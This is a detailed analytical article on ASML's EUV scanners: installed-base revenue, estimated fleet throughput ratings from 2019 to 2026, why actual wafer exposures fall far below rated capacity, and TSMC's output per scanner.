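ASML does not publish the number of upgrades it sells. The closest figure is its revenue from "service and field options", which it also calls installed base management. This revenue rose by 26% in 2025, from €6.5 billion to €8.2 billion. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the increase to more machines in the field, heavier use by some customers, and more field upgrades of EUV scanners. Of these, only the upgrades raise a scanner's rating. The total also includes service and upgrades for ASML's much larger fleet of DUV machines.

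The 3800E upgrades account for a large part of the 2025 increase in installed-base revenue. ASML booked the money for bringing these scanners up to 220 wafers per hour as installed-base revenue, although it was part of the price of a new machine. In July 2025, Dassen estimated that this was worth about ten percentage points of growth in EUV system sales. ASML sold €8.3 billion of EUV systems in 2024, so ten points is about €0.8 billion, roughly half of the €1.7 billion increase. This is a mid-year estimate, and EUV system sales later grew faster than ASML expected then. Still, it suggests that sales of PEPs for older scanners grew much less in 2025 than the 26% increase in installed-base revenue would imply.

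The figures for 2026 are better evidence. ASML reported service and upgrade revenue of €2.5 billion for the first quarter and €2.8 billion for the second. In October, Dassen reported €3.3 billion for the third quarter and forecast €3.7 billion for the fourth, according to Roic AI's *ASML Holding NV* (2026). That makes about €12.3 billion for the year, 50% more than in 2025, whereas in July ASML had expected growth of just over 30%. Service revenue follows the size of the fleet and is fairly predictable, so most of the extra growth must have come from upgrades, as Dassen said of the third quarter. The unfinished 3800E upgrades cannot explain it, because ASML had planned to complete them in 2025.

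Even so, the revenue cannot be converted into wafers per hour, because ASML has not said how much of it comes from EUV machines or what each package costs.

### New capacity in 2025 and 2027

ASML has twice given a percentage for EUV capacity growth that exceeded growth in the number of machines. Both percentages are easy to misread as growth in what the whole fleet can produce.

In July 2025, Fouquet expected customers to "add about 30% more EUV capacity compared to 2024", with about the same number of new systems. He probably meant that the machines delivered in 2025 would have 30% more capacity than those delivered in 2024. He attributed the increase to the 3800E's higher productivity, and a 3800E at full specification is rated 38% higher than a 3600D.

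The arithmetic is weaker evidence than the wording. ASML had shipped about 267 scanners by the end of 2024. Adding 48 more at 220 wafers per hour would increase the fleet's total capacity by 30% only if the existing machines had an average rating of about 132. The average was closer to 148, so total capacity grew by about a quarter. "About 30%" could almost describe that increase too, but the match would be a coincidence.

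The figure also helps estimate how many 3800Es ASML delivered in 2024. If every scanner delivered in 2025 was a 3800E running at 220 wafers per hour, a 30% gain with the same number of machines implies an average of 169 in 2024. With 3600Ds at 160 and 3800Es at 195, only about a quarter of the 2024 machines would have been 3800Es. The share can be higher if ASML also counted field upgrades to the 2024 machines as capacity added in 2025. If 3800Es made up 15 of the 44 scanners delivered in 2024 and 42 of the 48 delivered in 2025, capacity added per delivered machine rises by 24% without the upgrades and by 28% with them.

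In the July 2026 call, Dassen said that the 30% rise in deliveries planned for 2027, from 65 ordinary EUV scanners to about 85, would raise the "wafer capacity that we're adding" by roughly 45%, because more of the scanners would be faster models. He listed upgrades to the installed base separately, as a further source of capacity.

This cannot be growth in total capacity. The fleet will have about 380 machines at the end of 2026, so 85 more would enlarge it by 22%. To raise total capacity by 45%, each new scanner would need twice the rating of the average installed one. The new scanners will run at about 232 wafers per hour, so the installed average would have to be about 116. The fleet's average was last that low in 2019.

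The average scanner delivered in 2027 should have a rating about 11.5% higher than the average one delivered in 2026 (1.45 / 1.30). Most of that increase comes from dropping an old model, the 3600D. Dassen said that ASML would essentially run out of 3600Ds in 2026, and that the "lion's share" of 2027's deliveries would be 3800Es, with a number of 3800Fs. If one machine in fifteen is a 3800F, the average for 2027 is 232 wafers per hour, which puts the average for 2026 at 208. A mixture of 3600Ds at 160 and 3800Es at 230 averages 208 if about 20 of the 65 scanners are 3600Ds. Because Dassen's 45% is rounded, the number of 3600Ds could be anywhere from about 18 to 23.

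All the ordinary EUV scanners delivered in the second half of 2025 were 3800Es, but Dassen confirmed that the first half of 2026 had included "quite some" of the older 3600Ds. An analyst on the July call suggested that this was because demand for 3 nm chips had lasted longer than expected.

### The average rating of the fleet

ASML has not broken down its shipments by model, so any fleet average needs an assumed split. The table below assumes that the 3400C made up about a third of deliveries in 2019 and the 3600D half of those in 2021. For 2024 to 2026, it uses splits that fit ASML's guidance. It counts all 27 scanners shipped before 2019 as 3400Bs, and the few High-NA machines in the later totals as ordinary ones. It rates the 3800Es shipped in 2024 at 195 wafers per hour, rising to 220 with field upgrades during 2025, and leaves out all other field upgrades.

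| Year | Assumed deliveries | Average rating of deliveries | Average rating of the fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17 × 3400B, 9 × 3400C | 120 | 115 | – |
| 2020 | 32 × 3400C | 135 | 120 | +5% |
| 2021 | 21 × 3400C, 21 × 3600D | 148 | 128 | +6% |
| 2022 | 54 × 3600D | 160 | 136 | +6% |
| 2023 | 42 × 3600D | 160 | 142 | +4% |
| 2024 | 29 × 3600D, 15 × 3800E | 172 | 146 | +3% |
| 2025 | 6 × 3600D, 42 × 3800E | 213 | 154 | +6% |
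| 2026 | 20 × 3600D, 45 × 3800E | 208 | 164 | +6% |

The 2022 figure, for example, is based on a fleet that averaged 44 of the 3400B, 62 of the 3400C and 48 of the 3600D over the year. At 112, 135 and 160 wafers per hour respectively, the 154 scanners total 20,978 wafers per hour, or 136 each on average.

The fleet average moves slowly because old machines stay in the fleet. Machines delivered in 2025 had an average rating 24% higher than those delivered in 2024, but they made up only about 15% of the fleet at the end of the year. In 2023 the fleet average rose 4% even though ASML delivered the same model as the year before, because each new 3600D was still faster than the average machine in the fleet.

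Errors in the assumed split between models have little effect on the averages. Moving ten machines from one model to the next changes the average for 2022 or 2026 by less than two wafers per hour. The uncertain total for 2025 also has little effect. ASML's October statement that 65 scanners is over 50% more than the year before implies at most 43 ordinary scanners in 2025. The 48 must therefore include High-NA machines or scanners that ASML shipped earlier. Using 43 instead lowers the 2026 average by less than one wafer per hour.

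The rating of the 3400B matters more for the early years. If it were 105 wafers per hour instead of 112, the fleet average would be 108 in 2019 and 134 in 2022, and growth over that period would be 24% instead of 19%.

Mixing doses would cause a larger error. The advertised ratings of 125, 170 and 160 give a 2022 average of 154 instead of 136, which makes the scanners look less productive relative to their rating than they were. The growth also appears in the wrong years, with the average rising by 9% in 2020 but only 2% in 2022, when ASML was replacing machines rated at 20 mJ/cm² with faster ones rated at 30.

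PEPs could raise all these figures. For an upper limit, suppose that every 3400B runs at 137 wafers per hour, every 3400C at 160, every 3600D at 185, and every 3800E at 230. The next table shows what each source contributes to the fleet average in 2026, compared with 2019.

| Source of the increase | Needs new machines? | Wafers per hour added to the 2026 average |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models in the fleet | Yes | 48 |
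| 2024's 3800Es raised from 195 to 220 | No, but cannot recur | 1 |
| PEPs on the 3400 series | No | 0 to 8 |
| Upgrades to the 3600D | No | 0 to 12 |
| Earlier 3800Es raised from 220 to 230 | No | 0 to 2 |

The average rating in 2026 therefore lies between 164 and 185 wafers per hour. The 3800E upgrade contributes little because few machines received it. Even if ASML upgraded 30 machines instead of 15, the gain would be less than 2% of the fleet's capacity at the end of 2024.

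The 3600D has the widest range because it is the most common model, with about 172 machines by the end of 2026. Its upper limit has the weakest support, since reaching it would require every customer to have bought what was shown in a factory demonstration. The jump in installed-base revenue suggests that the true average is well above 164 by now, but much of that revenue came in the second half of 2026, too late to raise the full-year average by much.

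For 2022 the same exercise gives an average rating of 136 to 153. The top of that range assumes that every 3400-series machine was upgraded before the year began, and it is 34% higher than the 2019 average. Output per scanner grew by 125% over the same period, so even on that assumption, most of the increase must have come from scanners running closer to their ratings.

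## Why scanners expose far fewer wafers than their rating allows

In 2022, the average EUV scanner made 925 exposures a day, 28% of the 3,264 it could have made by running nonstop at its rated 136 wafers per hour. In 2019 the figure was 15%. Part of the shortfall comes from scanners that are not yet running, from downtime, and from doses above the one ASML uses in its tests. After allowing for all three, scanners in late 2022 still seem to have spent only about half their available time exposing wafers.

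### The ratio by year

The table divides output per scanner by the fleet's average rating. The last two columns leave out scanners in their first one or two quarters after shipment and use the average rating of the remaining machines.

| Period | Exposures per scanner per day | Average rating × 24 hours | Actual-to-rated ratio | Ratio with a one-quarter delay | Ratio with a two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
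| 2019 | 411 | 2,760 | 15% | – | – |
| 2020 | 634 | 2,880 | 22% | 27% | 31% |
| 2021 | 853 | 3,072 | 28% | 32% | 37% |
| 2022 | 925 | 3,264 | 28% | 32% | 36% |
| Q1 2023 | 779 | 3,367 | 23% | 25% | 28% |

The ratio nearly doubled between 2019 and 2021 and then stopped rising. Because ASML rounds its totals, the 2019 ratio could be anywhere from 12% to 17%, but rounding changes the 2022 ratio by less than a percentage point. Upgrades make the 2022 ratio more uncertain than rounding does. If chipmakers had already bought every available throughput upgrade, the average rating would have been 153 and the ratio 25%.

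### Installation and downtime

A scanner makes no production wafers until engineers have assembled and tested it at the customer's site. Malik describes an extreme case, the first High-NA scanner, which ASML shipped in the fourth quarter of 2023 and which exposed its first wafer in the third quarter of 2024. An established model should take much less time than this new type of machine. If installation takes one or two quarters, the scanners running in 2022 had a ratio of 32% to 36%. Installation therefore explains only a small part of the low ratio.

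Once a scanner is running, it still stops for repairs, maintenance and upgrades. These are the availability figures found for EUV scanners:

| Date | Scanners | Availability | Stops for upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Ordinary EUV | about 75% | Included as downtime |
| Late 2019 | Ordinary EUV | about 85% | Left out |
| Early 2022 | Ordinary EUV | a little under 90% | Not stated |
| Early 2022 | NXE:3600D only | about 93% | Not stated |
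| July 2026 | High-NA | 84% | Not stated |

The 2019 figures come from *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019), and the 2022 figures come from SemiWiki. I found no later figure for ordinary EUV scanners. ASML is aiming for 90% on its High-NA scanners in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to van Gerven.

Much of the early downtime came from the light source. Fomenkov put the availability of the source alone at just over 85% in 2019, excluding upgrades. That is about the same as Cutress's figure for the whole scanner, so the rest of the machine can't have added much downtime. Tin from the plasma gradually dirties the collector mirror, and replacing the mirror took 28 hours on the NXE:3400B. ASML gave the NXE:3400C a modular source that cut this to under 8 hours.

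Fomenkov reported that a collector lasted about 100 billion light pulses, or 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses per second. With a replacement every 23 days, cutting the stop from 28 hours to 8 reduces the time lost from 4.8% to 1.4%. The saving is at most 3.4 percentage points, because scanners don't fire continuously and so need new collectors less often. In van Schoot's chart of 60 scanners, the modular machines had availability up to 4% higher than the others. Faster repairs to other parts of the source probably contributed to that difference.

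Better availability explains little of the 90% rise in the ratio. Availability rose by 19% from 2019 to early 2022 if the newer figure ("a little under 90%", taken here as 89%) includes upgrade stops, and by only 5% if it excludes them.

### Doses above the test dose

ASML rates most of its EUV scanners at a dose of 30 mJ/cm², and chipmakers often need more. EUV photons carry so much energy that a given dose contains few of them. Van Schoot gives the example of a contact hole, used for an electrical connection, that is 10 nm across and receives about 1,000 photons at 20 mJ/cm². The resist absorbs about 300, and roughly 100 of those determine where the edge of the hole falls. With so few photons, random variation can leave a hole misshapen or closed, and a higher dose reduces that risk.

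Chipmakers do not publish their production doses, so the closest evidence comes from resist tests on ordinary EUV scanners. In van Schoot's 2021 results, the best resists needed 50 mJ/cm² for lines repeating every 26 nm and 53 mJ/cm² for contact holes repeating every 40 nm. A year later, van Schoot reported 40 mJ/cm² for the lines. These results come from development work on finer patterns than many production layers have. ASML also uses a dose in this range, 50 mJ/cm², to rate its first High-NA model on its *TWINSCAN EXE* product page.

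Van Schoot also modelled dense contact holes, allowing at most one failure in a million. In the model, an ordinary EUV scanner needed a dose of 79 mJ/cm² and exposed only 100 wafers per hour, even with a 500-watt source, about twice as powerful as those in the field in 2019. The comparison was part of an argument for High-NA scanners, so van Schoot had a reason to choose a pattern that ordinary ones print slowly.

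An average dose of 50 mJ/cm² would have cut the fleet's speed by about a quarter. On the 3400C, each extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds per wafer, so going from 30 to 50 lowers output from 135 wafers per hour to about 95. The 3600D slows down less. Van Schoot's 2022 talk puts its speed at customer sites at 180 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 160 at 30, a difference of 2.5 seconds per wafer. At 50 mJ/cm² it should expose between 117 and 131 wafers per hour. The lower number assumes that it spends 10 seconds per wafer on handling and movement, like the 3400C. If the 3400B slows down as much as the 3400C, the 2022 fleet averages about 100 wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm², compared with its rating of 136.

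Two other losses of light have a similar effect:

- **Dirty collectors.** Maas and colleagues specify the 3800E's 220 wafers per hour for a clean collector. On the 3400B, the collector lost 0.15% of its reflectivity per billion pulses, which adds up to 15% by the time it needs replacing. If the laser cannot make up the difference, a scanner with the 3400C's timings runs about 5% below its rating on average.
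- **Pellicles.** A pellicle is a thin film that keeps particles off the mask. Light crosses it on the way to the mask and again on the way back, so a film that transmits 90% leaves 81% of the light. This would slow a 3400C by about 13%. By early 2022, chipmakers had used pellicles in production for over a year, but only on selected layers.

### Lot changes and research

ASML measures rated throughput on wafers with 96 identical fields. In a factory, wafers arrive in lots of up to 25, and the next lot often needs a different mask and different settings. A scanner running at 160 wafers per hour finishes 25 wafers in just over nine minutes. If it then waits one minute for the next lot, it loses about 10% of its output. ASML and its customers have not published how long these pauses last.

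Scanners also expose fewer wafers when they have to wait for wafers to arrive. A scanner cannot start a layer until the wafers have been through etching, deposition and the other steps that follow their last exposure, so a slow machine elsewhere in the factory can leave the scanner idle. Public data do not separate these waits from pauses between lots.

Some scanners are used for research and development instead of production. Maas and colleagues' map of EUV sites includes IBM's research centre in Albany, imec's in Leuven, and Intel's development site in Hillsboro. ASML's total includes research wafers, so research lowers the ratio only because engineers run fewer wafers and stop more often to change settings and measure results.

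The High-NA fleet shows how much development work can reduce exposures. Its machines are used almost entirely for development, and their 430 to 490 exposures a day are 10% to 19% of their rating, depending on the model. The ratio for the whole EUV fleet was also in that range in 2019, when many of its scanners were new and chipmakers were only starting volume production. The number of ordinary scanners used for research is unknown. If research scanners made up a tenth of the 2022 fleet and exposed almost nothing, the ratio for the rest would still be only 31%.

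### The busiest scanners

The best machines came much closer to their ratings. According to Maas and colleagues, a 3600D first exposed more than 3,000 wafers in one day, or 78% of its rated output, in February 2022. In June 2022, a 3600D first averaged more than 2,900 a day, or 76%, over a week. They credit faster scanners, more mature systems, and customers' improvements to their processes and operations.

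The weekly record is more useful than the daily one, because a scanner can reach a high daily output simply by avoiding a breakdown. Sustaining 76% for a week also requires a steady supply of wafers. Even the weekly record does not show that a whole fleet could do the same. The factory may have given that scanner an easy, low-dose layer, and may have made other machines wait to keep it supplied.

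Far fewer machines came near that pace over a full year. In 2022, only 51 scanners, about a third of the fleet, exposed more than half a million wafers. Half a million a year is about 1,370 a day, which is 36% of a 3600D's rating, 42% of a 3400C's and 51% of a 3400B's. Many of the other scanners arrived during the year and had only a few months to reach half a million.

### Chen's estimate of idle time

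Chen calculated 904 exposures a day for late 2022 and built three scenarios to explain that figure. In all three, production runs at 120 wafers per hour and research at 128.

| Scenario | Production time | Research time | Idle time | Production wafers per month | Exposures per scanner per day at these shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the time for production | 20% | 20% | 60% | 933,333 | 1,190 |
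| Production matched to TSMC's reported output | 5.3% | 28% | 67% | 247,333 | 1,013 |
| Heavy yield losses added | 9% | 26% | 65% | 420,000 | 1,058 |

The last column, which is not from Chen, multiplies his time shares by his speeds. The results are all higher than the 904 exposures per day he was trying to explain. At about 124 wafers per hour, a scanner needs 30% of the day to make 904 exposures, so his assumptions imply about 70% idle time.

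Chen made a separate error in his monthly wafer numbers by counting each production exposure as a different wafer. His figure of 933,333 is 20% of a third of the quarter's 14 million exposures, and it is far more wafers than chipmakers were producing. To reach a realistic 250,000 a month, he had to cut production's share of exposures to 5.3% and assume 57 exposures per wafer. Neither step is necessary, because at 15 exposures each, 250,000 wafers need 3.75 million exposures a month, about 80% of what the fleet made. The scenarios are therefore not evidence that research dominated EUV use or that chipmakers were exposing the same layers repeatedly.

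This error does not affect Chen's estimate of idle time, and the split between production and research doesn't either, because he gave them almost the same speed. The estimate depends on how many scanners he assumed were running, how many hours they were available, and their speed. Chen counted every scanner shipped and spread the exposures over all 24 hours, so he counted machines under installation or repair as idle. The next table corrects for installation and repair one at a time, using 89% availability.

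| Assumption | Share of time exposing, one-quarter delay | Share of time exposing, two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|
| All scanners shipped, 24 hours a day, 124 wafers per hour | 30% | 30% |
| Leaving out scanners still being installed | 33% | 37% |
| Counting only available hours | 38% | 41% |
| Lowering the speed to 100 wafers per hour (dose of 50 mJ/cm²) | 47% | 51% |

These corrections lower the idle share from about 70% to about half of available time. Chen was still right that scanners spent a lot of time not exposing wafers. But that half includes pauses between lots, slow research work and waits for wafers, so it doesn't mean that half the fleet was switched off for lack of orders.

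Dose is the least certain assumption. The share of time spent exposing would be lower at 40 mJ/cm², because the scanners would be faster, and higher at 60 mJ/cm².

Chen's alternative explanation was that scanners ran almost all the time at very high doses, possibly over 100 mJ/cm². Dose alone could explain the low output only if a 3400C averaged 110 to 120 mJ/cm², even after the corrections for installation and downtime, and a 3600D averaged more. That is at least double the doses in the 2021 resist tests and well above the 79 in van Schoot's model. It is also incompatible with the daily record of 3,000 wafers, which gives a 3600D 28.8 seconds per wafer and limits its average dose to about 45 to 55 mJ/cm². Some layers may need 100, but the whole fleet could have averaged that much only if production doses were far higher than any in ASML's published tests.

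### How much of the gap could close

If every scanner had exposed half a million wafers in 2022, an average fleet of 151, based on quarterly counts, would have made 75 million exposures instead of 52 million, or 45% more, and the ratio would have been 42%. But this fleet count includes machines that were still being installed. If scanners start work one quarter after shipment, the total is about 69 million, or 33% more than the actual figure. With a two-quarter delay, it is 63 million, or 21% more. All three totals are low in one respect, because they count the 51 busiest scanners at half a million wafers each, and those scanners had already exposed more than that.

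Half a million wafers a year is a modest target for newer models but a hard one for the oldest. At 50 mJ/cm², a 3400B can expose only about 83 wafers per hour. With 85% availability, it would have to expose wafers for about 80% of its available time to reach the target. A 3600D at the same dose and 93% availability would have to do so for about half of its available time.

The ratio cannot come close to 100% at doses like these. A fleet averaging 50 mJ/cm², available 93% of the time and never short of wafers, would reach about 68%, and pauses between lots would lower that further. Raising availability from 89% to the 95% that DUV scanners achieve would add only 7% to output. If better resists let a chipmaker cut the dose from 50 to 40 mJ/cm² without more defects, a 3400C would expose 17% more wafers per hour.

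Part of the gap closes when deliveries slow, because fewer scanners are waiting to start running. In 2022, getting every shipped scanner running would have raised output by roughly 10% to 20%. The fleet is now much larger relative to deliveries, so in 2026 the same step would add about 5% to 9%. Most of the remaining gain would come from keeping available scanners supplied with wafers, which depends on orders and on the rest of the factory.

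### Utilisation in 2025 and 2026

Chipmakers now have strong reasons to keep their scanners busy, because those that cannot buy enough new machines lose more from each idle hour on the ones they have. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML's supply is expected to fall short in those years and that some customers have already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

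There is some direct evidence of heavier use, but no published utilisation rate. Dassen cited heavier use in explaining ASML's 2025 service revenue, but only by "certain customers", and he included DUV machines as well. Tom's Hardware also describes factories pushing older systems to higher utilisation.

The strong upgrade sales of 2026 are better evidence. A factory with plenty of idle scanner time has little reason to pay for faster scanners, so at the factories that bought upgrades, scanners were probably limiting output, or managers expected that they soon would. Statementdog's summary of the July 2026 call also describes strong customer demand for more capacity in their existing factories.

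The average scanner's rating has risen to between 164 and 185 wafers per hour. If scanners still averaged 925 exposures a day in 2026, as in 2022, the ratio of actual to rated exposures would have fallen to between 21% and 23%. A fall that large would be surprising during a shortage, although higher doses at the newest nodes could cause some of it. If the ratio has stayed at 28%, the average scanner makes about 1,110 to 1,260 exposures a day, and the fleet will make roughly 140 to 160 million in 2026.

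The true figure may be higher. Kandek's notes imply 1,570 exposures a day, probably for scanners at leading factories, which would be 35% to 40% of the average rating. Even that is only about half the ratio of the record week in 2022. Malik correctly warns that better uptime and utilisation can raise output only to a limit, but nothing published shows that the fleet as a whole has reached it.

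## What chipmakers' own figures show

TSMC, the largest user of EUV scanners, reports that its average scanner exposed twice as many wafers a day in 2023 as in 2019. ASML's worldwide counts show a similar 2.25-fold increase between 2019 and 2022. But TSMC's totals for scanners and wafers imply that its output per scanner tripled, probably because many of its scanners had barely come into use in 2019. TSMC's output per scanner was also roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times that of other chipmakers in 2020 and early 2021.

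### TSMC's comparison of 2019 and 2023

TSMC presented the comparison at its technology symposium in Amsterdam in May 2024. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*, compiled the numbers:

| Measure | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners, cumulative | 1 | 10 |
| Share of the world's installed scanners | 42% | 56% |
| EUV wafer output | 1 | 30 |
| Wafers per day per scanner | 1 | 2 |
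| Particle contamination on masks | 1 | 0.1 |

"EUV wafer output" almost certainly means exposures, not finished wafers. In 2021, TSMC called its measure "EUV wafer move", according to *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant* (Zafar, 2021), and in a factory a "move" is one wafer completing one step. TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV on more layers than its first EUV process, a 7 nm version called N7+, so thirty times as many finished wafers would have needed far more than thirty times as many exposures.

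The comparison gives multiples but no scanner counts. *TSMC now reportedly operates over half of global EUVs, weighs high-NA adoption* (Liang and Ke, 2024) notes that neither TSMC nor ASML has disclosed how many scanners TSMC owns. The multiples can still be checked against ASML's shipment totals. If TSMC's fleet grew tenfold while its share of the world's scanners rose from 42% to 56%, the world's fleet must have grown by a factor of 10 × 42/56, or 7.5. ASML had shipped about 223 scanners by the end of 2023, which implies a starting fleet of about 30. ASML's cumulative shipments passed that number in early 2019.

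The next table repeats the test for several possible starting dates. In each row, TSMC ends 2023 with 56% of 223 scanners, or 125.

| Starting date | Scanners shipped worldwide | TSMC's 42% | Growth to 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 27 | 11 | 11.0 times |
| End of March 2019 | 31 | 13 | 9.6 times |
| Average for 2019 | 40 | 17 | 7.4 times |
| End of 2019 | 53 | 22 | 5.6 times |

The starting date cannot be the end of 2019, because ten times 22 scanners would be 220, about as many as ASML had shipped worldwide by the end of 2023.

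TSMC's shares refer to installed machines, so the "2019" in its comparison can be slightly later. Cutress (2020), in *TSMC*, reports that installing and calibrating a scanner takes up to six months. Assuming a six-month delay, the scanners running in mid-2019 were the 27 shipped by the end of 2018, and those running at the end of 2023 were the roughly 200 shipped by the middle of that year. TSMC's shares come to 11 and 112 scanners, again a tenfold increase. "2019" therefore means sometime in the first half of the year, around when TSMC started EUV production.

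Liang and Ke relay industry estimates that TSMC had about 10 scanners in 2019, 84 in 2022 and more than 100 in 2023. The 2019 figure seems to be the 2023 estimate divided by ten, so it is not independent evidence.

### Double or triple

If output grew 30-fold and the number of scanners grew tenfold, output per scanner tripled, but TSMC reports that it only doubled. Rounding could just about explain the difference. If output grew 25-fold, which TSMC rounded to 30, and the number of scanners grew 10.4-fold, output per scanner rose 2.4-fold, which rounds to two. But this requires every rounding error to widen the gap, and the true increase per scanner to fall between 2.4-fold and 2.5-fold.

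Using average scanner counts makes the mismatch worse. TSMC's fleet grew quickly during 2019, so it averaged about 17 scanners that year, well above the 11 to 13 it started with. The average for 2023 was about 113, only 6.7 times the 2019 average. Thirty times the output would mean about 4.5 times as much per scanner.

The most likely explanation is that much of the 2019 fleet was not yet in production. TSMC started making chips with EUV that year, so its scanners spent a large part of the year in installation, testing and process development. If "wafers per day per scanner" covers only machines in production, and scanners were in production 60% of the time in 2019 and 90% in 2023, total output rises by a factor of 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 30. TSMC has not published these percentages or said which scanners it counts, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

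Doubling is the better figure for comparing established scanners, because TSMC states it directly and ASML's worldwide data support it. Doubling over four years means growth of 19% a year. A later Tom's Hardware article, *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, spreads the thirtyfold rise in wafers over six years, although TSMC's comparison ends in 2023. Spreading the doubling over six years would lower the annual rate to 12%.

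### TSMC and everyone else

TSMC has twice published its share of the world's EUV wafers alongside its share of scanners. In August 2020, Cutress reported that TSMC had about 60% of wafers and 50% of active scanners. TSMC had worked out the scanner share from ASML's public statements and its own purchase records. By June 2021, the wafer share had risen to 65% and the scanner share was still 50% (Frumusanu 2021, *TSMC Manufacturing Update*).

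If half the world's scanners make 65% of the exposures, they average about 1.9 times as many per scanner as the other half (65/35). The 2020 shares give a ratio of 1.5. If the 65% share applied to all of 2020, when scanners worldwide averaged 634 exposures a day, TSMC's scanners averaged about 820 and everyone else's about 440.

Frumusanu concluded that TSMC was "making much more effective usage" of its machines. The averages support this, but part of the gap reflects how the other scanners were being used. Intel had no EUV process in production, and Cutress mentions unconfirmed estimates that it had at least ten scanners, perhaps used only for early testing. ASML had shipped 85 scanners by the end of 2020, which leaves 42 or 43 outside TSMC. If ten of those belonged to Intel and exposed almost nothing, the ratio of TSMC's output per scanner to that of the remaining machines falls from 1.9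 to about 1.4. Some of the other chipmakers' machines were also still waiting to be installed.

It is not clear whether the wafer shares are cumulative. Cutress and Frumusanu both describe them as shares of cumulative wafers, whereas Zafar writes that the share "stood at 60% during the first half of 2020", as if it covered only those six months. The difference affects the comparison:

- **If the shares are cumulative,** TSMC's recent lead was larger than 1.9. The world's running total was roughly 17 million exposures in mid-2020, by interpolation, and 31 million in the first quarter of 2021. TSMC's part of it would have grown from about 10 to 20 million, or 71% of all exposures made in between. With half the scanners, that is about 2.5 times everyone else's output per machine.
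- **If each share covers only a recent period,** the ratios of 1.5 and 1.9 stand as they are.

TSMC's thirtyfold figure suggests that the shares are for a recent period rather than cumulative. If TSMC still had 1.9 times the others' output per scanner in 2023, its 56% of the scanners would have made about 71% of the world's exposures, or 48 million of the middle estimate of 68 million for that year. A thirtieth of that is 1.6 million for 2019. Adding 42% of the 4 million exposures made before 2019 gives TSMC a total of about 3.3 million by the end of 2019. To reach a cumulative share of 60% by mid-2020, TSMC would have had to make almost every EUV exposure in the world in the first half of 2020, when Samsung was also in production.

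This argument isn't conclusive, because the thirtyfold comparison may start from TSMC's slow pace in early 2019 rather than its total for the year. In that case, TSMC's 2019 output was higher than 1.6 million, and the shares could be cumulative after all.

On the same assumptions, TSMC's scanners averaged about 1,170 exposures a day in 2023, and other companies' scanners averaged about 610. Even TSMC's average would have been below 1,370 a day, a rate that the busiest third of the world's EUV scanners exceeded in 2022.

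### Dose, resist and pellicles

Shilov reports that TSMC raised its output per scanner by optimising the exposure dose and the photoresist. A more sensitive resist needs less light, which shortens each exposure, but lower doses cause more random defects. TSMC therefore had to find combinations that saved time without ruining chips. It has not published the doses or named the resists.

Lower doses alone are very unlikely to have doubled output. At 50 mJ/cm², an NXE:3400C takes about 38 seconds per wafer, including 10 seconds for handling and movement, so halving the dose would raise its output by only 57%. To double it, TSMC would have had to cut the dose to about 16 mJ/cm², below the 20 mJ/cm² at which ASML advertised the model's throughput. TSMC was also moving to finer patterns, which tend to need higher doses.

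*Innovations from the 2024 TSMC Technology Symposium* (Frazzoli, 2024), another account of the same talk, puts more emphasis on pellicles, the protective films on masks. It reports that Jun He, the TSMC vice president who gave the talk, called the quality of the company's own pellicles key to its higher output and cleaner masks. A particle on an unprotected mask can print the same defect on every chip, so cleaner masks mean fewer ruined wafers and interruptions for inspection and cleaning.

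He said that TSMC's pellicles offered 4.5 times the output of commercial ones, lasted four times as long and had 80 times fewer defects. These figures compare two products at one time and do not measure progress since 2019. Several reports confuse this comparison with a gain over time. Shilov's text says that TSMC increased pellicle lifespan fourfold by refining its pellicles, although the accompanying table labels the comparison correctly. Techzine's *TSMC is in better shape than ever, despite fierce competition* (2024) makes a larger error, reporting the 4.5 figure as a more than fourfold rise in chip yields.

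"Output" here probably means the number of wafers exposed before the film needs replacing. A film that lasts four times as long will expose about four times as many wafers, so the two figures mostly measure the same thing. If TSMC measures lifespan in days of use, the difference between the figures means about 12% more wafers per day, perhaps because the film lets more light through.

The effect on scanner time is harder to judge. A factory replaces the film away from the scanner, so the scanner can expose other layers in the meantime. A longer-lasting film therefore saves scanner time mainly by reducing interruptions, and it may matter more for mask costs than for scanner time. The improvement in masks did start early. Frumusanu writes that TSMC had used its own pellicles since 2019, and more widely in 2020, and expected its EUV masks to last about as long as DUV masks by the end of 2021.

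The 2024 talk did not mention faster machines, but TSMC's annual report for 2020 lists more powerful and more stable light sources among that year's improvements, along with resist, pellicles and mask blanks. From 2019 to 2023, the average rating of the world's fleet rose by about 23%, and TSMC's probably rose slightly more, because a larger share of its scanners were new. Some of TSMC's doubling therefore came from the higher speed of equipment it bought from ASML.

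Tom's Hardware suggests several other possible causes, including predictive maintenance, better job scheduling and metal-oxide resists. It calls its account of the dose changes speculation, and TSMC has not confirmed that the other factors contributed to the doubling.

### TSMC since 2023

TSMC does not appear to have updated its figures for output per scanner, so estimates for later years are based on the size of its fleet. Tom's Hardware puts that fleet at 130 scanners in mid-2024, which matches 56% of the roughly 235 that ASML had shipped by the end of March that year. The article estimates that TSMC "likely" has about 200 in 2025.

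A total of 200 EUV scanners at TSMC by the end of 2025 looks too high. ASML delivered about 92 machines in 2024 and 2025, and TSMC would have needed around 75 of them to reach that total. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Invests over USD 12.3 Billion in EUV* (2024), which cites a Taiwanese newspaper, forecast just over 60 deliveries to TSMC in those two years. That would have raised its total from 125 in late 2023 to about 185. If TSMC kept its 56% share, it had about 176 scanners at the end of 2025 and will have around 213 at the end of 2026.

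TSMC's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 both mention improvements in the "application efficiency" of EUV scanners but give no number. An energy-saving programme gives a better indication of how busy the machines are. TSMC reports that the programme cut a scanner's power draw by 44% at a given moment, but it expects to save only 8% of the machine's yearly consumption, based on a trial in one factory. The controls adjust power to production demand. If they reduce power only while a scanner has no wafers to expose, the scanners in the trial had none for about 18% of the time (8/44).

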